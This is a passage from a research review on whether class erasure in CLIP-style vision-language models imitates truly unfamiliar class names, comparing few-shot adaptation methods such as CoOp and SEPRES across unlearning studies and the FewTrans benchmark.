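Kravets and colleagues conclude that erasing classes has much the same effect as leaving them out of training. This holds for most of the methods, but they score so low on both kinds of model that the scores could not differ by much. TaskRes and SEPRES, the two methods with a free vector per class, score almost twice as high on the erased models as on models trained without the classes. On birds, SEPRES reaches 56.4% after erasure and 28.6% on models trained without birds.

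These two methods depend least on the names, so the most likely reason is that the erased models still have useful image features for the classes. The result also qualifies the success of SEPRES, which leads SEP by 26 points on the erased models but by only 7 on models for which the classes are really new. In those models, the embeddings of unseen words keep their random starting values, so different names still produce different inputs.

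The models trained from scratch are a limited guide to the full CLIP. ImageNet has just over a million images, while CLIP was trained on 400 million image-text pairs, so its image features work much better on unfamiliar things.

### Names, image features or both?

Learned name embeddings are meant for cases where the image features are good but the class name is unfamiliar to the text encoder. SSD could also damage the image features, because the loss in its first step depends on both encoders and its rule can shrink weights in either. A linear probe on the erased models would measure this damage, but Kravets and colleagues do not report one. SEPRES still reached 76.9% after the erasure, only 5 points below its score on the original CLIP, which suggests that most of the visual information survived.

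Studies of ordinary image classifiers have also found that erasure often leaves the features usable. In *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026) erased one of the ten classes of CIFAR-10 with several methods. After SalUn, the classifier recognised none of the erased class's pictures, but a linear probe on its features recognised 93% of them. They attribute this failure to a mismatch between the features and the classifier's weights, which in CLIP would correspond to the text features. However, a good probe result alone doesn't prove that knowledge survived, because a probe on the features of a model that had never trained on the class also recognised 77% of these pictures.

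Yong, Ong and Chan (2026), in *Erased, but Not Gone*, tested SSD itself on CIFAR-10. They compared models' features using a similarity score that equals 1 when two models arrange the pictures in the same way. For the erased class, models retrained without it scored 0.80 against one another. The original model scored 0.58 against the retrained models and the SSD model scored 0.60, so erasure had barely moved the features towards those of a model that never saw the class. *Are We Truly Forgetting?* (2025) likewise finds that most erasure methods leave features close to the originals after removing 100 ImageNet classes.

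The erased names probably carry less usable information than real unfamiliar names. With four pictures per class, CoOp reached 58.3% and CLIP-Adapter 68.7% on the missing names of LAION-Beyond, but only 15.7% and 4.0% on the erased models. The datasets and encoders differ, and the erased datasets have more classes, but that can hardly explain a difference of 65 points for CLIP-Adapter. A real unfamiliar name still has fragments that distinguish it from other names, and the erasure may have removed even those. CoOp's fall from 71% to 15% therefore probably exaggerates how much it depends on having seen the classes before.

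Erasure would better imitate an unfamiliar name if it changed only the link between names and pictures. *Machine Unlearning in Hyperbolic vs. Euclidean Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) describes a method that targets this link in image-text models. After erasure, a linear probe could still separate pictures of the erased classes.

The comparison also includes no method that learns name embeddings. Such a method would replace the erased embeddings with new, distinct ones, so the text encoder would no longer receive identical inputs for different classes. But the new names would still pass through an encoder with some of its weights shrunk, whereas SEPRES adds its vectors after the encoder. FSNL's results on LAION-Beyond came from an intact encoder, so they don't show how well learned names would do here.

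### Tests with names that are really rare or new

No one seems to have published a reply to Kravets and colleagues, and researchers still use the standard tests. *PERL* (2026), for example, evaluates a new method with the base/new protocol on the usual datasets.

Another approach is to collect classes that are newer than the encoder, as Agarwal and colleagues did for NOVA. *Zero-Shot Vehicle Model Recognition via Text-Based Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) uses ten car models launched after 2023, excluding facelifts and variants of older cars. Its test set has only ten pictures per car model, too few to rank methods reliably, and new cars can still share a brand name and styling with older ones.

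Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Few-shot Transferability of Pre-trained Models with Improved Evaluation Protocols*, build their benchmark, FewTrans, from harder existing datasets. They leave out Caltech101 and the pet and food datasets because current models already do too well on them. FewTrans includes 1,394 kinds of fungi, mostly with Latin names such as "Agaricus cupreobrunneus", and 38 plant diseases, whose names combine ordinary words in unusual ways. Each test has 2 to 15 classes with at most ten training pictures per class. Luo and colleagues average the results of 600 tests per dataset because the choice of pictures can change the result greatly. In one example with a single picture per class, accuracy on satellite images ranged from below 50% to above 80%.

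The table gives accuracy in percent on the two datasets with the rarest names. Fine-tuning changes all the weights of an encoder, so these encoders are no longer frozen.

| Method | Fungi | Plant diseases |
|---|---|---|
| Typed names, no training | 38.7 | 46.0 |
| CoOp | 51.9 | 70.9 |
| Fine-tuned image encoder, with names | 52.7 | 80.1 |
| Fine-tuned text encoder, with names | 62.5 | 80.3 |
| Both encoders fine-tuned, with names | 54.8 | 77.2 |
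| Image encoder with small adapters (TSA), no names | 64.5 | 86.2 |

CoOp clearly improves on typed names here, which is further evidence that unfamiliar names alone did not cause its collapse on the erased models. On fungi, training the text encoder helps much more than training the image encoder, as expected if the names are the main problem. The best method on both datasets ignores the names. But averaged over all ten datasets, fine-tuning the text encoder does better than this method (83.8% compared with 82.3%), so names are still useful when they are familiar.

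FewTrans also tests new classes, for which the methods get no training pictures. On these classes, all six specialised methods, including CoOp, CoCoOp and KgCoOp, had lower average accuracy than unadapted CLIP (69.3%), while fine-tuning both encoders raised accuracy to 71.3%. The losses were not consistently larger for rare names. With CoOp's context, accuracy fell from 39.3% to 31.5% on new kinds of fungi but rose from 59.2% to 65.0% on new plant diseases, and the largest loss was on new aircraft types (from 61.5% to 46.2%).
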